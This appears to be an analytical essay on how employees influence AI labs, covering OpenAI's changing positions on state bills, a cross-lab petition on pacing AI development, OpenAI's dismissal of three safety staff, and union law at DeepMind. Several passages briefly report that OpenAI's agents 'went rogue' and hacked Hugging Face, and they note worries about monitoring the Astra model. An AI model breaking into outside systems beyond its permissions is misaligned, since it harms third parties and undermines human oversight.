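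Brockman called the donation personal. Employees criticised it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a post on the subject to staff on 1 June. OpenAI published the post that day as *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that it had never given money to a super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It added that employees could donate in a personal capacity, which applied to Brockman as well as his critics.

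The post did not ask Brockman to stop. Ten days later he told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it" and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message was not public until the New York Times reported it on 30 September. Lovely, drawing on internal Slack messages, credits employees with forcing him to back down.

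The message is good evidence for that view. Brockman gave his reason privately, more than three months before the story became public, so he wasn't trying to impress voters or journalists. But he was writing to annoyed colleagues, who would have liked to hear that they had changed his mind. He may also have had doubts before Kwon's preview. Leading the Future had told the Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. It didn't, though the payment may simply have been late. In a May interview, Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

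Yildirim puts more weight on public opinion, since hostility to AI and data centres had made the group toxic to candidates. Two of the clearest signs of this came after Brockman's message. In July, Politico compared the group to the Death Star, and in September, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse its money. But public hostility was already growing by June, and it would also have made the donation more embarrassing for employees.

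Staff probably deserve much of the credit for Brockman cancelling his second $25 million donation to Leading the Future. It was an easy concession, since OpenAI lost nothing and Brockman kept the money. Leading the Future still had his first $25 million and had also raised $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Stan reports that some OpenAI employees also started a fund in July, promising a total of over $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That was too late to influence Brockman's decision. The cancelled donation was about 125 times the size of their fund, so employees changed the balance of campaign money far more by complaining than by donating.

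### OpenAI's positions on state bills

In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to align its AI rules with federal and international ones and avoid duplicating them (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as an opponent of SB 53, the California law that makes frontier labs publish plans for handling catastrophic risks.

In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited its liability for disasters. According to Fortune (2026), a developer would not have been liable if its model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have covered cases in which AI helped someone create a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, developers would have had to publish safety and transparency protocols. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's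 global affairs team testified for the bill, PPC Land reports, while Anthropic opposed it. Hoodline's *OpenAI and Anthropic Clash Over Illinois AI Liability Bill* (2026), a local news article written with AI assistance, reported that OpenAI still supported the liability protection on 6 May.

A week later Illinois senators announced a very different bill, SB 315, which required large developers to publish safety plans, report catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026). The Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May (CNHI), and the House followed on 27 May (Perlo, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes its audit rule as the first of its kind (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier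 AI Systems*, 2026).

By then OpenAI had gone from supporting a broad liability shield to rejecting one, in less than eight weeks. In June it published a blueprint for national rules based on SB 315 and the equivalent laws in California and New York. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* lists the blueprint's contents, which include independent audits, whistleblower protection and "no blanket safe harbors", meaning no general exemption from liability.

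The change was smaller than it looks, because SB 315 also gave the industry something it wanted. Schweikert reports that lawmakers copied other states' laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, who hoped that matching state laws would serve as a single national standard. OpenAI had asked California for something similar in 2025. The blueprint also called on Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once national rules existed. The real concessions were the audits and the loss of the liability shield.

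OpenAI later changed its position in California. In August it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. On 9 September Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and promised to support state laws until Congress passed national ones. The company backed four California bills, according to Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the same day.

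The two new laws set up a system for auditing AI. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that can check AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). A California State Assembly analysis defined these audits as checks on whether a system complies with state law or meets an advanced safety standard. Both laws mainly regulate auditors, whereas the Illinois law makes labs hire them, so OpenAI gave up less in California than in Illinois.

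OpenAI's support also came after the legislature had passed both bills, too late to change any legislator's vote. Curi calls it an "11th hour" endorsement. It may have reassured Newsom, who had vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July employees of several labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace. They wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown or pause if it became necessary, but, as The Decoder stresses, they did not call for a pause.

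A GitHub user's first-day copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison.

thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a count from that first evening, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. It put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The last two are probably too low. LinkedIn showed 10,473 people at OpenAI, well above the 8,000 the company had planned to reach, and the DeepMind figure of 10,219 is more than twice what its staff's 2024 letter implied. If OpenAI had 8,000 employees, its share would have been 4.4%. On the other hand, the signatories included recruiters and salespeople, so the list overstates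 support among technical staff.

Executives signed as well, so this was not a case of staff confronting management. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories also took part in the Pentagon disputes. Aidan McLaughlin and Jasmine Wang had criticised OpenAI's contract, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori later resigned from Google.

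The signatories did not agree on what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who had just joined OpenAI's policy staff, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, accused the statement of "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replied that so many people could sign because the wording was cautious. The signatures therefore show broad support for preparing to slow down, but not for slowing down.

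Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Altman said he had already discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. In September Lehane told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks. Yildirim adds that the three were reportedly creating a body to set safety standards. This cooperation fits the petition's aim, but it isn't an international system for limiting the pace of AI. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

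There is no public sign that any lab slowed down because of the petition. OpenAI paused parts of its model development that summer because its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

The executives had little reason to resist the petition. A lab that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, while a limit on every lab harms each of them much less. The petition asked governments to help provide the binding commitment that was missing from the earlier game between two labs. It is good evidence that staff and executives shared a fear, but it does little to show that staff can make executives do something they don't want to do.

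### What changed OpenAI's mind?

The people who spoke to Curi cited staff pressure, OpenAI's own technology, or political backlash and safety incidents to explain the company's shift. The order of events helps separate these explanations. Several of the outside events in the table come from Axios' chronology.

| 2026 | Staff | OpenAI | Outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early May | | Backs the liability shield in Illinois | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find hidden security flaws |
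| Mid to late May | | | Illinois legislature passes SB 315 |
| June | Dispute over Leading the Future | Brockman stops donating; blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours | Anthropic calls for a coordinated pause mechanism |
| July | Fund for the rival super PAC; petition | Discloses the Hugging Face hack (21 July); endorses the petition | Illinois governor signs SB 315 |
| August | | Asks California to strengthen SB 53 | |
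| 9 September | | Backs four California bills and mandatory national rules | Newsom signs two of the bills |

The Hugging Face hack can't explain the changes in June, because Brockman's message and the blueprint both came before OpenAI disclosed the incident, the message by almost six weeks. But the hack explains the changes in August and September well. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 about a month after the disclosure. Shah linked the September announcement to the company's fear that AI could speed up its own development and to the agents that had gone rogue, in the Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Staff pressure may have contributed to these later changes, but they make sense without it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic can't have mattered much, since it came only a day before Lehane set out a position on four bills and a national framework.

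OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for asking for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, raises the possibility of a regulatory moat, meaning rules that a large company can afford to follow and a smaller competitor can't. But OpenAI was already a large company when it opposed SB 53, so this motive alone can't explain when it changed its position.

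The case for staff influence is strongest between early May and the end of June, when employees were angry about Leading the Future and OpenAI stopped defending the kind of law they accused its leaders of wanting. But legislators had just passed SB 315 with almost no opposition, so the liability shield had poor prospects. A company that wanted Congress to replace state laws also had good reason to endorse the strictest of them as a model. OpenAI's executives were also rethinking policy in other ways. Ball announced on 18 June, in *That Untravell'd World* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, that he would lead a new policy team under Kwon. He started on 6 July, after the blueprint appeared.

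The most useful evidence would be an internal message about SB 3444 like the one Brockman wrote about his donations. If OpenAI's lobbyists dropped the shield after employees complained and before the Senate voted, there would be a strong case that staff influenced the decision. If they dropped it only after SB 315 passed, the vote would be the simpler explanation. Staff may have contributed to the change in Illinois, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

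The company's explanation also overlaps with the staff's, because executives learn what their models can do from the people who build and test them. Pachocki, who is both a researcher and an executive, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If warnings like this persuaded Altman to support regulation, both the technology and the staff changed the company's position, but the staff would have done it by informing him rather than by using leverage. Researchers who persuade an executive that a danger is real don't need to threaten to leave, and they may keep this kind of influence even when they are easy to replace.

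### A complaint from Washington

Some policymakers think dissent among researchers has made the labs hard to deal with. Curi reports frustration in Washington with companies that oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy". A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to an accord it had recently signed with the president.

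The complaint has some basis. An Illinois legislator who relied on Niedermeyer's testimony in April would have found by the end of June that OpenAI no longer wanted a blanket shield. Officials negotiating with a lab need to know that its executives can keep their promises, which is less certain when an agreement must also satisfy several hundred researchers. Elected officials may also object that unelected researchers are influencing the law through their employer, although the same objection applies to the executives and their lobbyists.

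But the source was anonymous and close to an administration that many of these researchers had publicly opposed over Anthropic. Curi doesn't mention any agreement that OpenAI broke because of its staff. Companies without rebellious researchers also change their positions on bills, which is different from breaking a promise. OpenAI also kept its authority over its employees, as the three dismissals in October showed.

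Staff dissent can help a company in negotiations. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can sometimes get better terms if they plainly can't concede any more. An executive who can show that researchers would leave over a particular clause may convince officials that the company can't accept it. This works only if officials know the limit in advance. OpenAI's employees made their views on Leading the Future clear, but they had no agreed position on most bills, so an official could not have known which compromise would start the next revolt.

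## Dismissal, legal protection and the DeepMind union campaign

A lab can dismiss staff who dissent. It then has to replace them, as it would if they resigned, but it chooses who leaves and when. Dismissed staff usually forfeit their unvested equity, and their colleagues learn that they too might lose their jobs and equity if they protest. In the inequality, a dismissal can reduce n, the number of people willing to threaten to leave, but it may also increase r if the public or job applicants think it unfair.

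### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang, a programme manager, had called in March for independent lawyers to analyse the Pentagon contract.

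On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The Information had published an article on 1 September about concerns over the company's ability to monitor its Astra model, and the three denied leaking those concerns to the publication. They also denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR, and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors less access. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

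OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

The researchers' accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he said "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The letter said Balesni had taken care to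 remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI has good reasons to guard information. Test results can show an attacker where a model is weak, and an audit doesn't entitle every employee to decide what the auditors see. Most employers would dismiss someone who read an executive's email without permission. Wang has explained why she still had access but not when she used it. Korbak's case is more worrying for outside oversight. OpenAI has not explained which communications with its own auditor broke the rules, so colleagues who can't tell what Korbak did wrong will probably share less with METR.

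The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI punished misconduct, dissent or both. Forlini describes continuing controversy among staff, and the letter said current employees were "afraid to speak", though the people who wrote it had an obvious interest in saying so. No group of employees is known to have threatened to resign over the dismissals, and OpenAI is not known to have reversed them.

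### The Project Nimbus sit-ins

Google dismissed many more people in 2024, after employees opposed to Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government, held sit-ins on 16 April at its offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Some occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 within a week, according to No Tech for Apartheid, which organised the protest. The group said that some of those dismissed had only been bystanders, but Google said that all of them had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings.

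Some of the dismissed workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law in most private companies, arguing that Google had retaliated against them for protesting about their working conditions. They are not known to have won a ruling. Their case was difficult because they had to connect a foreign government's cloud contract to their own working conditions, and because they had protested by occupying Google's property. In the 1939 Fansteel case, the Supreme Court held that workers who seized a factory lost the law's protection even though their employer had broken the law first. Occupying an office for a few hours is much milder, but the precedent helps an employer who can show that a protest stopped other people from working.

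Google dismissed about 50 of the movement's insiders over the sit-ins and kept the contract. This outcome gave later organisers a reason to prefer petitions and unions to sit-ins.

### What American law protects

Most American employees work at will, which means an employer may dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A moral objection to a customer does not by itself protect an employee from dismissal.

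The main exception for protesters is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven workers who walked out of a Baltimore machine shop because it was too cold. The law does not cover supervisors. That excludes many senior researchers who direct other people's work, often the people whose departure would hurt a lab most.

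The act probably does not cover objections to how customers use a product. In a 1953 case, technicians in a dispute with a television station over a new union contract handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the Supreme Court upheld the technicians' dismissal. In 1978 the court took a broader view and protected workers who campaigned on political questions that affected employees in general, but it warned that some causes would be too remote from their interests as employees. A protest against autonomous weapons may well be too remote.

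The board's lawyers have sometimes disagreed. In 2021 its acting general counsel, Peter Sung Ohr, pursued a case on behalf of workers Google had dismissed after they protested against possible work for the US border agency. Google settled before a judge ruled on whether the law protected such an ethical objection. The general counsel is a political appointee, so staff can't count on the next one to take the same view.

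### A researcher who refuses military work

Suppose a lab in San Francisco tells an engineer to adapt its model for a classified military network, and the engineer refuses because they believe the contract is wrong. The lab can probably dismiss the engineer, because labor law protects joint action and the engineer acted alone.

The engineer would be better protected if the work were illegal. California's labour code forbids employers from punishing employees who refuse to take part in a violation of state or federal law. But the engineer would have to identify the law that the work would break, which is hard on a secret project. If the contract had an any-lawful-use clause, the lab would also reply that it permits only legal uses.

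Federal law could also help staff with religious objections. It requires employers to accommodate a sincere religious objection unless doing so would cause the business substantial difficulty, and it can cover moral beliefs held as strongly as a religion. A large lab could easily give a committed pacifist other work. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a Jehovah's Witness who quit after being moved to a department that made tank turrets could claim unemployment benefit. But an engineer who supports some military work and objects only to this contract would find it much harder to use these rules.

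Now suppose nine colleagues join the engineer. If they sign a letter calling the contract immoral, they are acting together, but their complaint is about the lab's customer. They have a much better claim to protection if they ask for a rule that lets staff decline military projects without losing pay or promotion, because that would change their own duties. The wording of a protest may therefore matter as much legally as the number of people who sign it.

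The ten might then stop the military task but continue their other work. This is legally one of the riskiest options, even though it seems the most moderate. The board has long treated refusing part of the job while accepting normal pay as an unprotected partial strike. A full walkout over working conditions is better protected, but the lab may hire permanent replacements and need only offer the strikers their jobs back when vacancies arise.

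If the lab dismissed the ten unlawfully, the board could order it to reinstate them with back pay. The board can't impose punitive fines, and a contested case can take years. Such an order is a modest deterrent for a company that pays engineers millions of dollars.

The engineer could also report the project. Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has protected whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that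 it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

These rules would give the engineer little help. Adapting a model for a military network is not a safety job in this sense, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The law also does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those who may receive a protected report. Korbak would therefore have trouble relying on SB 53 for his conversations with METR, although reports he made inside OpenAI might qualify.

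Federal law also protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report certain abuses, including violations of law connected with a contract and substantial dangers to public safety, to Congress, an inspector general or their own management. It does not permit anyone to give classified information to a journalist, and it might not cover the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon uses for some AI work. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover AI workers more generally.

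If all this fails, an engineer in California can resign and join a competitor the next day. The state has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, and since 2024 it has applied that rule to clauses signed in other states. The engineer must still leave trade secrets behind and would lose any unvested equity. Californian law therefore gives more protection to an engineer who leaves because of the contract than to one who stays and tries to change it.

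British staff may find it harder to leave. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes to keep some of its British employees from working for a rival for up to a year, while still paying them. A year is a long time to be away from AI research, so a threat to join another lab is less convincing.

### The DeepMind union campaign

In early May 2026, a week after Google signed its classified Pentagon deal, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition, which would make the union the body that bargains for a group of employees. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, noted that the staff as a whole had not voted, a point Google also made. The union did not say how many members had taken part, so the 98% figure doesn't show how much support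 it had in the London office.

The members wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. They also had three demands about how DeepMind should operate:

- Google should restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.
- An independent body should oversee the ethics of the company's work.
- Individual employees should have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

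One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had always got their leverage by making controversial projects too costly to continue. The researcher hoped that a union could restore that leverage by winning a place in ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board. The CWU also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini, but none is publicly known to have taken place. Sofia Liguori, who belonged to the union campaign before resigning in October, later said that a strike would give staff great leverage, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

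The CWU said Google rejected voluntary recognition in a letter dated 19 May. Google offered instead to negotiate with the CWU and Unite, another British union, through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The offer opened 20 working days of talks, which the two sides could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks produced no recognition agreement. WIRED reported that the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent tribunal that can require an employer to recognise a union.

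The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an earlier application by the same two unions, concerning Google UK, from November 2025. It had not led to recognition by May 2026.

The DeepMind vote had not taken place by 1 December. Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that it would cover about 1,200 employees in London. Two anonymous organisers said they took inspiration from the Serbian student movement, which avoided having a single leader the authorities could target. They described management as "timid" about opposing the union since Liguori criticised the company's military contracts and its lifelong ban on disparagement. Steinhorn also reported that Google was considering changing that ban in existing contracts.

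Steinhorn's newsletter belongs to The Worker Agency, a labour advocacy firm, and the account relies mostly on union supporters, whose description of management's mood may be wishful. They did say that Google had opposed the union, first arguing that unions were undemocratic and later that the law limits what a union may negotiate.

Another union is recruiting at Google. On 2 November Google agreed to let Prospect, which represents many professionals, meet staff in its British offices. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a legal right of access had come into force three days earlier, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI, and its campaign does not centre on military contracts. Its arrival gives staff a second way to organise but might also divide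 them.

### How the recognition vote works

According to *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications received from 30 October 2026, the committee can accept an application only if at least 10% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit (the group the union would negotiate for) belong to the union. In a group of 1,200, that means 120 people. If more than half are members, the committee can normally recognise the union without a ballot. Otherwise, the union must win a majority of the votes cast.

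Under the old rules, a union also needed yes votes from at least 40% of the whole group, which would have been 480 people at DeepMind. The organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the office would vote and most of those voting would support them. If 610 people voted and 310 said yes, the union would win now but would have lost under the old rules. However, a union that only a quarter of the staff had voted for might struggle to organise a strike.

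Google can't dilute the vote by hiring, because only people who were in the bargaining unit when the committee received the application may vote. It also may not dismiss or threaten workers during the process to influence the result. The committee can order the company to remedy a violation, and can declare the union recognised if the company disobeys. If Google dismissed a union official to influence the vote, the committee could declare the union recognised immediately. American staff who sign an open letter have no comparable protection.

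The Central Arbitration Committee normally has ten working days to accept an application. If the two sides disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit, they have 20 working days to settle it, and the committee has another ten to decide. Two more stages, of ten and 20 working days, come before the ballot. Without extensions, the DeepMind ballot could take place as late as mid-January if the two sides agree on the unit, or late February if they don't. The committee often extends these periods. When the CWU applied to represent the staff of one Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, the case took more than a year and ended without recognition, according to the committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026).

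If the unions lost, they could not apply again for substantially the same group for three years. Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable.

### What recognition would compel

If the unions win, Google must bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays. If the two sides can't agree on how to negotiate, the committee can impose a procedure, and a court can order Google to follow it. An imposed procedure also requires Google to consult the unions about training. But Google would not have to accept any particular proposal, and it would have to negotiate over other subjects only if it agreed to.

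Google is therefore right about the limits of what the law compels it to bargain over. It worded its refusal in May in the same terms, with a spokesperson saying the company had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", as Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The unions know this limit too. In its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite the Union asked staff to support bargaining over the same three subjects and did not mention weapons.

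Recognition could still help the campaign indirectly. Union representatives would meet management regularly and could raise military work even if Google refused to negotiate about it. They would also have a reason to recruit members who cared more about pay than about military work, and those members might later support a protest. But a union that depends on them may focus on pay.

### Could DeepMind staff strike over military work?

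A British union can call a strike without being recognised by the employer if it ballots its members, gives the employer notice and has a trade dispute. The law defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. If the union meets these conditions, the employer can't sue it for the losses the strike causes, and dismissing people for taking part is normally unfair. Employees who stopped work on Gemini without a union ballot would have much weaker protection.

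A 1977 case resembles the DeepMind dispute. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa because its members opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

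In 2003, the House of Lords held that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a trade dispute, because they disagreed with the school about what their jobs required. DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse projects is very similar, so a strike over it has a good chance of being lawful.

Google could cite the CWU's statements about ending military use to argue that the right to refuse was a pretext. In 1982 Lord Cross warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer write the subject into employment contracts. The requirement that a dispute relate "wholly or mainly" to employment is also stricter than the rule in force in 1977. The union's case would be stronger if it balloted only on the right to refuse and was willing to settle for it.

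The table shows which issues Google would have to negotiate and which could probably justify a lawful strike. The last column is a prediction, because no British court has ruled on a dispute over military AI.

| Demand | Would recognition compel bargaining? | Could it justify a lawful strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Better pay, hours or holidays | Yes | Yes |
| Individual right to refuse projects | No, only by agreement | Probably |
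| Independent ethics body | No, only by agreement | Doubtful |
| Restored pledge on weapons and surveillance | No, only by agreement | Probably not |
| End to use by the American and Israeli militaries | No, only by agreement | Probably not |

All the demands that started the campaign therefore depend on Google's consent. A strike over pay would be lawful and could hurt the company just as much, but Google could end it by paying staff more, without giving up its contracts.

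### What a right to refuse would change

The right to refuse is the demand Google could most easily accept, and its effect would depend on how the agreement defined taking part in a project. The conscience clause in British abortion law lets medical staff refuse to "participate" in treatment. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the clause covered hands-on work but not the duties of two senior midwives who supervised and supported the staff doing it.

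A similar definition at DeepMind would protect an engineer who refused to adjust Gemini's filters for the Pentagon, but not one who refused to improve Gemini's reasoning, even though the Pentagon would benefit from that work too. A broader definition would let almost anyone who works on Gemini refuse their work, which Google could hardly accept while it sells the model to armed forces.

A narrow right to refuse work would protect individual consciences more than it would restrain the company. If a military project needed five engineers and 40 people at Google had the skills, the first 35 refusals would change only who did the work. The 36th would leave Google one person short, and it would have to delay the project, train someone or hire. The right would therefore give staff leverage only if nearly all the qualified people refused.

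Few of those people are likely to be in London, because hands-on work inside a classified American network normally requires a US security clearance, which the government rarely gives to foreigners. Under a narrow definition, most of the 1,200 employees in the ballot would gain the right to refuse Pentagon work they would not have been asked to do. They could still refuse to work on projects for Britain's armed forces or other customers if those projects needed their direct help.

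## Capital, compute and the automation of AI research

Staff who fail to change a lab's policy can leave and start their own lab with a different policy, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021. Starting a lab now costs far more, because it requires computing power that few companies can supply. AI is also taking over part of the research, which could make staff who threaten to leave easier to replace.

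### The price of starting a rival lab

Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, about $54 million a day, the 2021 round would cover little more than two days of this spending, and the $2 billion that Mira Murati raised for Thinking Machines Lab would cover just over five weeks.

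A new lab doesn't have to spend this much from the start. It can test ideas on small models, and famous researchers can still raise billions. But Abdalla proposes that dissenters take business from their old employer by building a competitor, and that would require a model customers would accept as a substitute.

Researchers who left to start their own lab would probably get their computing power from companies with their own interests in AI development. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI arm alone. Alphabet and SpaceX train rival models, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so researchers who quit over military work might still be paying a military supplier. They could, however, refuse to sell their own model to the armed forces.

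Researchers can avoid these costs by taking a job at an existing lab, so the price of computing power does little to stop them from leaving. But it means that most of them must choose among policies set by other executives.

### What the labs owe

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | $10.9 billion loss | About $1.8 billion profit |
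| Latest fundraising | Seeking money at a $1.25 trillion valuation | $119.5 billion share sale at about $1.5 trillion |
| Computing | Plan to spend about $600 billion by 2030 | About $900 billion in commitments |

OpenAI depends heavily on investors. Its loss grew in the third quarter from $10.1 billion in the second, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With stock pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion on $10 billion of revenue. The company closed a $122 billion funding round in March and is already raising more. It has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The computing figure in the table is older than the others. CNBC reported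 it in February, three months after Sam Altman had spoken of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Anthropic's reported losses overstate its financial weakness. According to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025 was an accounting charge. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its November listing and a concurrent private share sale raised $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026)), of which it kept about $117 billion.

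But Anthropic also has large spending commitments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) found that $70.7 billion of them fall due in the twelve months after September. At the third quarter's rate, revenue over four quarters would be $67 billion. Anthropic can cover the gap from its new cash, but it will need growth to make later payments. Kahn notes that it owes much of the money regardless of how much people use Claude, while many customers can leave at short notice.

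These commitments make some staff demands far more expensive than others. If Anthropic alone stopped improving Claude, it would still owe an average of nearly $18 billion a quarter over the year while customers moved to better models. A ban on every lab, which is closer to what Jacob Coxon suggested, would stop rivals from pulling ahead, but Anthropic would still owe the money. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. B − b in the earlier inequality is therefore very large for a pause, whereas a new clause in a military contract adds nothing to the computing bill.

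A lab's dependence on investors can also strengthen its staff's bargaining position. In November 2023 the threatened resignations put OpenAI's share sale at risk, and mass departures today could frighten the investors it is asking for money. A threat to resign should therefore worry OpenAI more during a funding round than it would Anthropic, which has already raised its money. There is no public example since 2023 of staff timing a protest to a funding round.

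### Who has the votes

The companies that supply the most money don't necessarily control the labs.

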